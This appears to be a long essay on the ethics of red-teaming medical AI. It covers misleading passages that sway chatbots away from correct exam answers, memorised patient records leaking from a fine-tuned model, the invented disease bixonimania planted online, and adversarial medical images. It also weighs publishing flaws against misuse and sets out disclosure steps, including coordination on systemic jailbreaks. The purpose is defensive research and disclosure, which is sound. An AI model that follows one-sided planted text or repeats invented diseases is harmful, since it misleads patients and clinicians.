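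GPT-4.1 did well on the unmodified questions, so it probably got most of the medicine right. But the team asked it to argue for a wrong answer, which may have led it to stretch a weak association or invent one. An example in the appendix suggests that this happened. The question asks how chemotherapy caused some hearing loss in a man with bladder cancer. The expected answer is the mechanism of cisplatin, a drug well known for damaging hearing. The added text instead describes how doxorubicin, another chemotherapy drug, supposedly damages hearing through free radicals. Doctors worry about doxorubicin mainly because it damages the heart, so a specialist would at least want evidence for the claim about hearing.

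The appendix also calls the shortest version of this text "contradictory information", although the second requirement was that the text not contradict the correct answer. GPT-4.1 still answered correctly after the one-sentence and ten-sentence versions, but not after the twenty-sentence version.

The three requirements did not apply to two other kinds of passage. One listed information missing from the case and argued that nobody could be sure of the correct answer without it. The other presented a diagnosis outside the answer options as more likely. For an exam question with a settled answer, that conclusion is wrong even if every sentence leading up to it is true. These passages lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score less than the others did, to 65.7% and 73.4%.

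Clinicians need not review every passage. If they read a random sample of n passages and find no errors, the error rate in the whole set is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in a sample of 300 would therefore suggest an error rate below 1%, or at most about 13 of the 1,273 passages written to support the most plausible wrong option. The reviewers could also remove passages that might endanger a patient who read them out of context, such as an accurate description of a drug's benefits that leaves out who must not take it.

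### Colleagues and sources that do not exist

Manczak and colleagues presented the wrong suggestions as the beliefs of a senior clinician and colleagues, and told the model to check them independently. This is realistic, since doctors hear mistaken opinions from colleagues, and it avoids asserting anything false about medicine. But the messages still falsely claim that someone holds these opinions, and medical review cannot correct that because the clinician and colleagues do not exist.

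The claim that the user had found the passage is also false, because GPT-4.1 wrote the passage for the test. This claim may itself have worsened the model's performance. Claude Sonnet 4 did much worse when the passage was presented as something the user had found than when it was presented as additional context. The two messages also differed in other wording, so the claim may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a team that checks only the medical content may miss the part of the message that influences the model.

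Invented statements from doctors or health organizations pose little risk while they stay inside a test. People can think of writing "my doctor says" without reading a research paper, and a sentence about an unnamed clinician is of little use to anyone who finds it in a dataset. The risk is greater when the statement names a real hospital or health agency, because it could then circulate as that organization's advice. Researchers could avoid some of this risk by using real disagreements, such as cases in which two doctors read the same scan differently.

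### Real patient records in an isolated system

In privacy research, accurate text can still do harm, because the harm comes from true statements. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) examined how much a model trained on medical records would reveal about the patients in them. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an openly available model, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from 192 small family practices in the United States. Every patient's record contained at least one of six sensitive entries, including HIV, bipolar disorder and abortion.

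The team then gave the model varying amounts of information about a patient and had it write a clinical note. When it received only facts that an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, an average of 4.8% of each note matched the patient's records word for word. When it received details of the latest appointment that a billing clerk or household member might know (the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice), 95.9% of the notes contained at least one copied passage.

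The model also revealed diagnoses. The team measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a diagnosis receives a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give 0.5. Given the appointment details, and counting only outputs that mentioned the condition, the model reached 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. The HIV figure was 0.32 lower among matched patients whose notes were not in the training data, so the model was probably drawing on the records rather than inferring diagnoses from age or sex.

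Ronaghi and colleagues protected the patients mainly by controlling where the data could go. They worked under a data use agreement and with the approval of Stanford's ethics board. All clinical text, including the notes, stayed in an access-controlled computing environment. They had another language model, GPT-5, judge whether the outputs revealed a diagnosis, using a secure version approved for patient information. Every example passage in the paper is invented.

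These measures make it unlikely that a reader will learn anything about a real patient, but they leave other risks. The ethics board waived consent, so patients could not choose whether their records were used in the experiment. The trained model can reproduce parts of those records, so its weights need the same protection as the notes, but the paper's ethics section does not cover what happened to them. Isolating the system also does not keep the method from attackers, because the paper describes it and the released code implements it. An attacker would still need access to a model trained on identifiable notes, and the team tested a model it had built itself rather than one in use at a hospital.

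The invented examples also have a scientific drawback, because readers cannot judge the real outputs for themselves. In a sample of 200 stretches of generated text, the team found that its method was right about all 100 it classed as standard template wording and 94 of the 100 it classed as revealing. This is reassuring, but outsiders cannot check the result.

A more cautious design would train the model on notes about invented patients and test whether it reveals their contents. This would put nobody's privacy at risk, but the result might be less realistic. Doctors often copy text from one visit's note into the next, and models tend to memorise repeated text. Among the memorised passages that revealed something specific to one patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. Invented notes would have to repeat text in the same way to give a fair estimate of how much the model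 leaks.

### The invented disease

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team ran a test that had no accuracy requirement and did not use an isolated system. They invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which supposedly turned the eyelids pink after exposure to blue light from screens, and described it in two blog articles and two papers on a preprint server, where researchers share work before peer review. Osmanovic Thunström explained in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she wanted to show her students how information travels from the web into language models.

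Chatbots soon repeated the claim. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania a relatively rare condition and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which drew on reporting by *Nature*. One AI tool said it affected one in 90,000 people, according to Straight Arrow News' *The truth behind a medical condition that never existed*.

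The surviving text of one preprint confirms that the team posted the fake research. The evidence for the chatbots' answers is weaker, consisting of Osmanovic Thunström's account and a few quoted replies. Press reports omit how many questions the team asked and how often the disease came up. Some answers followed questions that already contained the word "bixonimania". When she described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested ordinary causes such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out.

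The experiment probably also reveals less about training than she intended. The first preprint appeared on 26 April 2024, and companies usually take months to train and release a model. A chatbot that described the disease that month had most likely found the blog posts or the preprint through a live web search. If so, the experiment shows how easily a planted page can reach a patient through search, without corrupting the model. That is still a serious weakness, and an outsider can exploit it without access to anyone's device or account.

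### How the fake papers spread

The team tried to limit the harm by choosing a mild condition and filling the papers with jokes that a human reader should have caught. Osmanovic Thunström said they also consulted physicians and patients. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), mentions a "BS design" in its title and lists three nonexistent authors, Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep. It describes its participants as "made-up" and thanks a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a cartoon villain.

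Most of these clues appear deep in the paper, however. The abstract reports a statistically significant result from a randomised trial of fifty people and never mentions that the participants were imaginary. A dermatologist might notice that it refers to skin types Q and Z, since the real scale runs from I to VI, but a hurried reader or a search system that retrieves only the abstract would probably miss this. Other details make the paper seem genuine. It claims that an ethics board approved the study, and it cites two articles on bixonimania from 2023, before the team had begun to publicise the disease.

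Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), in *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, studied 250 patients with dark skin around the eyes and described bixonimania as an emerging form of the condition. Bixonimania was invented to test whether AI systems filter out false information, and this mention put it into a peer-reviewed journal. The mention takes up one sentence and does not affect the study's measurements, but Osmanovic Thunström thinks it made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real.

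The preprint server withdrew Izgubljenovic and colleagues' paper on 10 April 2026, 23 months after posting it. Straight Arrow News reported that the article by the Indian doctors had also been retracted. The news site then asked Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT about the symptoms, and none mentioned bixonimania. When it asked about the disease by name, all three said it was not real. The chatbots may simply have found news coverage of the hoax, so they could still present a different invented disease as real.

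These accounts report no harm to patients, and one of the AI tools reportedly told people with the condition to see a doctor, which is sensible advice for sore eyes. Nevertheless, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026) lists the episode in a database of AI incidents and hazards.

The team could have learned much of this without publishing anything. It could have tested whether a language model questions an absurd source by putting the fake papers into a private document library, connecting the model to it and asking about sore eyes. That would not have shown whether a commercial search service would find and rank the papers, which was the more alarming part of the result. A public test needs at least a fixed end date and someone who watches for citations and tells the citing authors immediately. A warning in the abstract would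 also have protected readers, although it might have spoiled the test by changing the chatbots' answers.

### What other safeguards leave uncovered

Bixonimania also shows the limits of inventing a disease or drug to keep a test harmless. Nobody can take a drug that does not exist, so a model that recommends one puts no patient at immediate risk. But once the name is public, the researchers' own text may be the only information about it, and a search for the name will lead to the fake source. Invented names can also make a model look weaker than it is. Its training data contains many warnings about thalidomide that might help it resist a false claim, but nothing about a newly invented drug.

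The table compares the main safeguards. Most of the entries are judgements about how each one works, since few studies have compared them directly.

| Safeguard | What it helps prevent | What it does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Medically accurate text | False medical claims spreading if the text gets out | Attackers copying the method; false claims about who said something |
| Clinician review | Errors and dangerous omissions in the test material | Misuse of material that is correct |
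| Simulated patients | Real people receiving bad advice during the test | The material spreading afterwards |
| Isolated system | Test text or patient data reaching outsiders | Readers learning the method from the paper |
| Separate research account | Test text entering a real user's history or records | The provider storing the text or training on it |
| Invented drugs or agencies | Someone taking a real drug or blaming a real body | The invention passing for fact once it is public |
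| No real patient text in the paper | Readers learning about a patient | Leaks from the model or the stored data |

Simulated patients are the easiest of these to justify. Lee et al. and Manczak et al. used simulated patients or exam questions, so no real patient received the bad advice. But scripted patients ask the planned questions in the planned order, so the test would not show what happens if a real patient mentions a pregnancy halfway through or ignores the answer.

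A separate research account matters most when the system remembers earlier conversations or connects to medical records. If a researcher tests a chatbot from a personal account, the planted text may influence its answer to a later question about their own health. In a hospital, a test on a live system could leave a false note in someone's chart. A research account with invented records avoids both problems, provided it does not share a document library with real users. The researcher should also check whether the provider trains on conversations, and opt out if possible.

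Researchers can easily isolate a model that anyone can download, such as MedGemma, by running it on a computer with no internet connection, but they cannot isolate a model available only through the developer's servers. An isolated model may also differ from the deployed product, which may have extra filters, web search and standing instructions. A team could do most of its work on an isolated copy and then run a few harmless cases on the real service to check whether it has the same weakness.

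The choice of subject can reduce the risk further. In MedQA-Followup, added context lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy by 45.6% on basic science questions and by 55.1% on questions about patient care. A team could therefore demonstrate most of the effect with passages on cell biology, which few patients would act on, and write passages about treatment only to measure the remaining difference. It would also gain little from combining messages, because Manczak and colleagues found that 85% of the combinations they tried did less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

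The team can label the material, whatever it contains. The warnings in the bixonimania papers failed partly because they appeared in only some parts of the text, and both people and software often read just one part. A dataset of misleading passages has the same problem if the only warning is on its front page. Researchers can leave labels out during the test to avoid alerting the model, then add one to every passage before they store or share the data. An attacker can delete the label, but it may still stop an honest reader or a company's data filter from mistaking the passage for medical advice.

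## Weighing publication against misuse

A team can keep its test passages accurate and its patient records secure and still help an attacker, because anyone who reads about the method can write new passages. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) called this kind of danger an information hazard, a risk that true information, as it spreads, will cause harm or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom distinguishes information hazards partly by what spreads. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, create a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details, since a capable person may work them out. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a dangerous possibility that was already public. In medical AI, a file of working prompts is a data hazard, the finding that one-sided text can overturn a correct answer is an idea hazard, and a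 news story about either is an attention hazard.

A team can publish that a flaw exists without publishing how to trigger it. Its report can describe the affected systems, the access an attacker needs, the success rate and the possible harm, but leave out the prompts, code or altered images. This separation is difficult for simple flaws, because even a one-sentence description of a misleading conversation gives an attacker most of what they need to recreate it. It is much easier for altered images, which take software to produce.

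### Arguments for publishing

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Developers and hospitals can repair only the flaws they know about. They learn about flaws from publications. | Publication leads to repairs. |
| Rediscovery | Attackers will probably find the flaw themselves. Publication adds little to what they would soon know. | Publication adds little risk. |
| Informed use | Hospitals and clinicians decide how far to rely on a system. They decide badly if they do not know its limits. | Researchers should make those limits public. |
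| Pressure | Developers put off repairs when delay costs them nothing. Publicity makes delay costly. | Publication speeds up repair. |
| Reproducibility | Any result may be wrong. Other researchers need the method and materials to check it. | Researchers should release both. |

The first premise of the repair argument is hard to dispute, but the second is weaker than it looks. *FAQ on Medical Adversarial Attacks Policy Paper* (Finlayson, March 2019) said that senior decision makers at hospitals and insurers were investing heavily in machine learning and generally did not know about adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model err. Computer scientists had formally described such inputs in 2004, so fifteen years of technical papers had apparently not reached the people buying the systems.

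A private report is a more reliable way to inform a developer, but it may not go any further. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. It found that organisations rarely share the reports they receive with others whom the flaw affects, so a researcher who finds a flaw in many models has to contact each developer. Nobody can contact every hospital that runs its own copy of a downloadable model, because some are unknown to the researcher. Publication is most useful for reaching these hospitals, which need to know which systems have the flaw and what to watch for. The developer also needs the exact prompts, but the researcher can send those privately.

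Some evidence suggests that models improve after researchers publish a weakness. Manczak and colleagues reran BiasMedQA, a 2024 test that puts a wrong suggestion into the opening question. The suggestion barely affected the two GPT models, though MedGemma 4B lost 17.3% of its normal score. Developers may have trained their models to resist the published test, or general progress could explain the result. Any repair was narrow, since misleading background in a later message still swayed the GPT models.

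The argument from informed use also supports publishing that the flaw exists, but a vague warning is not enough. A hospital choosing between two products can use figures showing that one follows wrong suggestions far more often than the other, but not a general statement that chatbots can be misled. Bostrom points out that the danger sometimes comes from having only partial information, and that the best response is then to provide more. A hospital might also want the prompts to test its own setup, but it could get them from the team on request.

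### Whether attackers would find the flaw anyway

*Risks of AI scientists*, a 2025 perspective on systems that carry out scientific research, justifies publication partly on the ground that people could already have identified the vulnerabilities from existing knowledge. This is a typical form of the rediscovery argument, and it is reasonable for this paper, whose authors neither developed nor tested specific exploits. It applies less easily to a team with a thousand working prompts, because other people may know that a weakness exists without being able to exploit it.

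The argument became prominent in AI in 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version to show that holding it back was futile. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) answered this kind of reasoning by arguing that one should consider all possible wrongdoers, not only the most capable. The students proved that people with their training could rebuild the model, but many others could not have done so.

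According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps attackers who can apply a piece of knowledge but could not have discovered it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". Its size depends on the flaw. Almost anyone can paste a one-sided article into a chatbot and notice that the answer changes, so few people need a paper to learn this. Designing an image change that a radiologist cannot see takes much more knowledge, so the argument that attackers would discover the method anyway is weak.

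Publishing a flaw also has less benefit when the flaw is easy to rediscover. If an amateur can find it, the developer, with a large staff and full access to the model, can probably find it too. Publication then mainly helps hospitals and clinicians, who are less likely to look for flaws themselves.

Some researchers argue instead that another team will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should disregard this and ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This seems right for setting norms, since otherwise every team could justify publishing by saying that another team soon will. But it can mislead a team deciding about one paper, because withholding prompts protects nobody if a rival's paper has already made the same prompts public.

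### Pressure on developers and checks by other researchers

Evidence from ordinary software supports the pressure argument: Longpre and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Arora and colleagues, which found that disclosure sped up patches. But a software vendor usually knows how to write the patch and needs only a reason to hurry. When nobody knows how to fix a flaw, publicity cannot produce a real repair and may instead lead to a superficial one, such as a filter that blocks the published prompts but not reworded versions.

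Most of the pressure on the developer probably comes from the public learning that the flaw exists and that the developer has known about it for some time. Publishing the exact prompts adds credibility, because a company can more easily dismiss a claim that nobody else can test. A team could get much of that credibility by having an independent group confirm the result before publication.

The best reason to release the trigger itself is reproducibility. Outsiders can spot the doubtful medical claim and the missing requirement in MedQA-Followup only because Manczak and colleagues published their instructions and examples.

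Scientists can check a result without the materials being released to everyone. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes an arrangement for hazardous biological data and code in which a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request and approved users sign an agreement. Those users can then replicate and extend the work. A similar committee could review requests for medical prompts, though this would take time and the committee might turn away legitimate critics.

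Bostrom notes that policies restricting information have often served special interests, so a developer should not decide who may examine evidence against its own product. He also describes a "norm hazard", the risk that convenient exceptions will weaken the habit of truthful reporting. A team that withholds its prompts can limit this risk by saying what it left out, instead of describing its method inaccurately to mislead attackers.

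### Arguments for restraint

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Some people would manipulate medical AI but cannot work out how. They could learn it from a publication. | Publication leads to more attacks. |
| Hard repair | Publication protects patients mainly by prompting a repair. Some flaws in models have no complete repair. | Publication may increase attacks without much protection in return. |
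| Slow hospitals | Attackers can use a publication immediately. Hospitals may need months or years to install a repair. | Publication puts patients at greater risk in the meantime. |
| Consent | Patients bear much of the risk from publication. They did not agree to it. | Researchers need a stronger justification than their own interest in publishing. |

An experiment on medical images illustrates the argument about skill. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, built models to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. They trained separate copies, computed small image changes that misled the copies, and applied the changed images to the original models. Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and from 87.6% to 37.9% on skin images. The attacker needed no access to the original models, though the copies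 had the same design.

Finlayson and colleagues released their code, so someone with ordinary programming skills could rerun an attack they could not have designed. This makes the first premise more plausible for code than for the general finding. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly argue that code mostly helps less capable attackers, since experts can rebuild it from the paper. Withholding code has probably become less effective since they wrote in 2020, because people can now ask a language model to write a program from a published description.

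The code also removes only one obstacle. An attacker still needs access to an image before the model reads it and a reason to want the wrong diagnosis.

Withholding information can fail if it attracts attention. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, and gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Leaving prompts out of a paper is unlikely to attract this kind of attention, but a developer's threat to sue the research team probably will.

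### Incomplete repairs and slow updates

Whether publication favours defenders depends heavily on what they can do with the information. Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publication often helps in computer security because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and automatic updates spread it. They contrast this with door locks. In 2003, a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system by hand in buildings around the world.

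They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion does not apply directly to flaws in medical AI, because they mainly had in mind people using AI as a weapon. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud exploited people's habit of trusting a familiar voice, which no company can fix with an update. A medical chatbot is more like ordinary software in this respect, because its developer can change the model on its own servers for every user at once. However, no known change fully removes some of the chatbot's weaknesses, which makes it more like the locks in that way.

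Image models had the same difficulty in 2018, when Finlayson and colleagues found no simple, general fix and noted that other researchers had quickly broken several promising defences. Making a model more resistant to manipulation often also made it less accurate. A hospital that installed a more resistant model might therefore give all its patients slightly worse diagnoses to protect the few whose images someone might alter.

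A hospital can act on a warning even when nobody can repair the model. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) proposed storing a digital fingerprint of each image at capture. An investigator could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had changed the image before it reached the model. To adopt this protection, the hospital would need to know only that image manipulation is possible. The second premise of the hard-repair argument can therefore be true and its conclusion false if defenders have some other protection.

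However, hospitals may be slow to introduce any protection. The 2018 paper gives the example of the International Classification of Diseases, the codes that hospitals use to record diagnoses. In 2013, most hospitals still used the ninth edition, from 1978, although the tenth had appeared in 1990. Switching editions could cost a major health centre up to $20 million and take up to 15 years. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that vulnerabilities in medical software were likely to persist for years.

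The example overstates the delay for a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers, because the hospital has nothing to install. It fits better for an image-reading model inside a hospital's own software. Even there, slow updates are a poor reason to keep a flaw secret, because a hospital that needs a year to update will finish later if it hears about the flaw later. They are a better reason to warn hospitals early and withhold the trigger until most have finished updating.

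### A risk that patients did not accept

Publishing a vulnerability and withholding it both expose patients to risks they did not agree to, so their lack of consent cannot settle which is better. It does give the team a reason to consult people outside the research group, who may weigh the risks differently from someone with a paper to publish.

*Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence* (Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues, 2024) recommends this kind of consultation to biomedical researchers. The framework grew out of ethics reviews of AI projects at Stanford. According to Stanford HAI's *Managing Risks in AI-Powered Biomedical Research* (2025), researchers in those reviews asked how to reduce the potential for misuse but had no idea what to do.

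The group examined three kinds of misuse. Someone could use a drug-discovery system to design poisons, as researchers showed in 2022 when they used one to generate more than 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Artificial patient data could produce false or misleading research results. Sensors that monitor patients' health could become surveillance tools. The group recommends restricting access to AI models, auditing the data behind them, being open about how they work and staying in contact with others with a stake in the research. It also suggests procedures for stopping a project when the potential risks outweigh the benefits.

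Some of this advice assumes that the researchers control the dangerous tool. A team that finds a flaw in ChatGPT can restrict access to its own prompts, data and paper, but not to ChatGPT. The advice to consult outsiders and set a rule for stopping is easier to apply. The team might ask a patient representative, a clinician and a hospital security officer whether a proposed warning would help them. They could not consent on behalf of every patient, but they might notice a harm that the researchers had missed. The team might also agree beforehand which result would lead it to withhold the trigger.

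Few studies would need so much care. At a National Academies workshop on computational biology, one speaker said that all such research might have some dual-use potential but that only a small portion raised clear concerns. The same is probably true of medical AI. For example, researchers who find that a chatbot does badly on cell biology questions can submit the result directly to a journal.

### Who would want to manipulate medical AI

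The argument about skill depends on there being people who want to manipulate medical AI and lack only the means. Finlayson and colleagues looked for such motives in 2019 and found that most were financial. American insurers use machine learning to help decide which claims to pay, and doctors and hospitals already shape their claims to influence the result. Some bill for a more expensive service than they performed.

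Some manipulation uses only true statements. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject the combination. It suggested billing for the separate conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. Each code submitted would be accurate, but the doctor would omit the equally accurate code for metabolic syndrome. The passages in MedQA-Followup also misled models through a selection of facts.

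An attacker may also want to help a patient. Finlayson and colleagues imagine a doctor who is certain that a patient needs an opioid and adds particular phrases to the record so that an insurer's algorithm will approve it. They also imagine a company that alters post-treatment images in a drug trial to make the drug look more effective. The 2018 paper adds a hypothetical insurer that alters borderline eye scans to avoid paying for surgery. *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias* (2025), a plan for a study of AI in reviews of medical evidence, listed corporations, interest groups and hostile states among the possible attackers.

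Finlayson thought it unlikely that people would attack diagnostic systems simply to hurt patients. He wrote that researchers had known how to hack pacemakers for more than a decade, and that few people seemed motivated to do it. In 2019, he and his colleagues knew of no sophisticated attack of this kind in health care, though cruder manipulation was extremely common.

This is only moderately reassuring today because it predates the wide use of chatbots for medical advice. Someone can manipulate these chatbots with ordinary text and no special equipment. Successful manipulation may also be hard to detect, since a manipulated answer can look like an ordinary mistake.

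If attackers are mainly motivated by money, publication may help them less than the skill argument suggests. Finlayson reported that hospitals spent up to $99,000 per physician per year on billing, and that some health care providers were already investing in software to optimise it. Organisations with such budgets can hire people to find weaknesses. Insurers, regulators and patients may be further behind, and would gain more from reading about a flaw. But if a lone vandal could exploit the flaw with a copied prompt, publication would help the attacker more.

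### An example with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show how these considerations combine. Suppose a team finds a flaw in a medical chatbot. Attackers already use the flaw twice a month, and without publication it would last 24 months. Publishing immediately with working prompts would raise the rate to ten attacks a month but lead to a repair after either 4 or 12 months.

| Course of action | Attacks per month | Months until repair | Total attacks |
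|---|---|---|---|
| No publication | 2 | 24 | 48 |
| Immediate publication, quick repair | 10 | 4 | 40 |
| Immediate publication, slow repair | 10 | 12 | 120 |
| Private report first | 2, then 1 | 3, then 4 | 10 |

Publication prevents eight attacks if the repair is quick and causes 72 more if it is slow. Let r₀ be the monthly number of attacks without publication and T₀ the months until repair, and let r₁ and T₁ be the same quantities with publication. If every attack does equal harm, publication reduces the total only when

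r₁ / r₀ < T₀ / T₁

To reduce misuse overall, publication must shorten the repair time by a larger factor than it increases attacks. In the example, attacks rise fivefold, so the break-even point is a repair after 4.8 months. A repair after 4 months comes six times sooner than it would have without publication, which is just enough. A repair after 12 months comes only twice as soon.

The calculation assumes the repair stops every attack, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If the quick repair stops only 80% of attacks, the rate falls from ten a month to two, which is where it started, and the total over 24 months is 80 instead of 40. The repair would have to stop 96% of attacks for publication to break even. Sakib and colleagues tested a defence on exam questions, and it stopped only about 94% even on the most favourable reading of their results.

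Interest in a published flaw may fade, which would lower the total. Publication may also reduce the harm from each attack if doctors who have read the warning catch some of the bad answers. In the slow-repair case, they would have to catch 60% of those answers for publication to do no more harm than silence.

The factor by which publication increases attacks is probably the hardest number to estimate. Researchers have studied attack and repair rates for ordinary software, but those rates may not hold for systems that nobody can fully patch. A current attack rate near zero would not settle the question either. It could be low because nobody knows about the flaw, in which case a few new attacks would be a large increase, or because nobody has a motive, in which case publication may add none.

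Repair time is easier to estimate because the team can ask the developer. The team can also see whether the flaw is in one company's filter, which might take days to change, or in the behaviour of every major model. How long the flaw would last without publication is less certain, because the developer might discover it next month or replace the model for unrelated reasons.

The last row of the table shows what the team might gain by telling the developer first. The rate stays at two a month for three months while the developer prepares a repair, then drops to one a month for four months while the last systems receive it, for a total of 10. This assumes that publishing during those four months would not attract new attackers to the unrepaired systems. If it raised the rate in those months fivefold, the total would be 26, still below 40.

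A private report costs something if the developer ignores it. Three months pass at two attacks a month, the team publishes, and the quick repair takes another four months at ten a month, for a total of 46. The delay has cost six attacks compared with publishing immediately. If p is the chance that the developer acts on the report, reporting first is better on average when

10p + 46(1 − p) < 40

This holds when p is greater than one in six, or greater than about 30% with the more pessimistic total of 26. The team therefore has good reason to report privately first even if it is fairly doubtful about the developer.

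## Reporting the flaw to developers, hospitals and regulators

A private report protects patients only if it reaches someone who can act on it. In early 2026, the security firm Mindgard reported flaws in two medical AI products about a month apart. One company's support system closed the report twice even though, by Mindgard's account, the flaws remained. The other company let Mindgard's testers check its repair before they published. The outcomes probably differed partly because the first company answered the testers only through customer support, while the second company's security team dealt with them directly.

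### The steps of a report

1. Identify who can repair the flaw. The team runs the same test on the medical product and, if possible, directly on the model underneath it. If only the product fails, the cause is probably in its instructions, filters or connections, which the company selling it can change. If the model fails too, its developer also needs a report.
2. Find a secure contact. Some companies list one in a small file called security.txt on their website. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and four partner agencies, recommends this file. It also advises companies to keep vulnerability reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident. A team that can find only a support address should ask for a security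 contact before sending details.
3. Send a report that the recipient can reproduce. It needs the exact prompts and answers, the date, the product version and the number of attempts that worked. It should also explain what could happen to a patient, because an engineer may not know which wrong answers are dangerous. Heidi Health's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) gives the example of a clinician who prescribes on the basis of invented output. The report should contain no real patient data.
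4. Agree an embargo. The two sides set a date and decide what will count as a repair, since there may never be a patch. Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* accepts filters and changed instructions, but not a measure that a simple rewording gets around. If the developer has to retrain the model, the team can offer more time in return for a temporary filter.
5. Escalate if nobody answers. Mindgard asks for an acknowledgement within seven days. After at least three attempts through several channels over 30 days or more, it may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC. A team that has found a flaw likely to injure patients soon should not wait that long.
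6. Publish. The team gives the company, the coordinator and any affected hospitals the date in advance, so that they can prepare to answer patients. The company may correct factual errors in the draft, but it should not have a veto.

The embargo has no standard length. Mindgard's policy gives 90 days in one passage and 30 in another. Heidi Health, an Australian company whose software drafts clinical notes, allows itself up to 90 days after confirming receipt, unless both sides agree to extend. If it doesn't respond within five business days, the tester may publish after giving five more business days' notice. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* allows the agency to publish as early as 45 days after the first attempt to contact an unresponsive company, even without a patch.

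For a medical chatbot, a 90-day embargo seems long if the developer only plans to add a filter, but short if it has to retrain a model. The team can reduce this problem by warning hospitals during the embargo. Mindgard's policy allows "limited defensive guidance" before the usual disclosure date when a flaw poses a severe safety risk.

### When many products share the same model

A company that sells a medical chatbot often rents the underlying model from its developer. The seller can add a filter within days, but only the developer can retrain the model, and the developer may not know how a hospital uses it. The table shows whom to tell, depending on the source of the flaw.

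| Where the cause lies | Who can repair it | Who else needs a warning |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital's own settings or accounts | The hospital | The supplier, if its default settings are unsafe |
| A product's instructions, filters or links to records | The company that sells the product | Hospitals that use it |
| One developer's general model | The developer; each seller can add filters | Hospitals, through the sellers |
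| A model that anyone can download | Each organisation that runs a copy | The developer, for later versions |
| Behaviour common to most developers' models | Nobody alone | A coordinator who can reach all of them |

Flaws that affect several developers' models are especially hard to report. CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes one attempt. Two people had reported ways to bypass the safety rules of general chatbots, one of which worked on eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. The center notified five developers on 6 March 2025, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published on 25 April. The first five had 50 days to respond before publication, and X had 17.

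The results are hard to judge. According to the published note, various companies provided statements and changed their services. Yet the note includes a statement only from DeepSeek, which described the problem as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the model's architecture. It lists the other six developers as having sent the center no statement, so a hospital using one of their models could not tell from the note whether anything had changed. The center's list also includes no company that sells a medical product built on one of these models, so a team that found a medical flaw would have to contact those companies itself or ask the coordinator to do so.

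Connected medical equipment offers a better precedent. Devices from many manufacturers contained Axeda, a remote-access program made by the software company PTC. *Cybersecurity*, by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reports that on 8 March 2022 CISA published an advisory on flaws in Axeda and the FDA alerted device users and manufacturers. PTC told manufacturers which version to install. When researchers found a flaw in the widely used program Log4j in 2021, the FDA asked device manufacturers to check whether their products contained it and to tell their customers.

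Sellers of medical chatbots could also run the reported test on their own products. But they could not install a corrected version if no developer had a model without the flaw.

Telling more organisations also makes a leak more likely, as CISA and its partners point out in their guide. Suppose, with an invented number, that each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the flaw during the embargo. The chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

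P(leak) = 1 − 0.98ⁿ

If each recipient of the report independently has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 13% for seven recipients and 64% for fifty. The team can limit the damage from a leak by sending the prompts that trigger the flaw only to those who will repair it. Hospitals need only the product's name, the kind of wrong answer to look for and a precaution, such as switching off one feature or checking every dose by hand.

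### Doctronic

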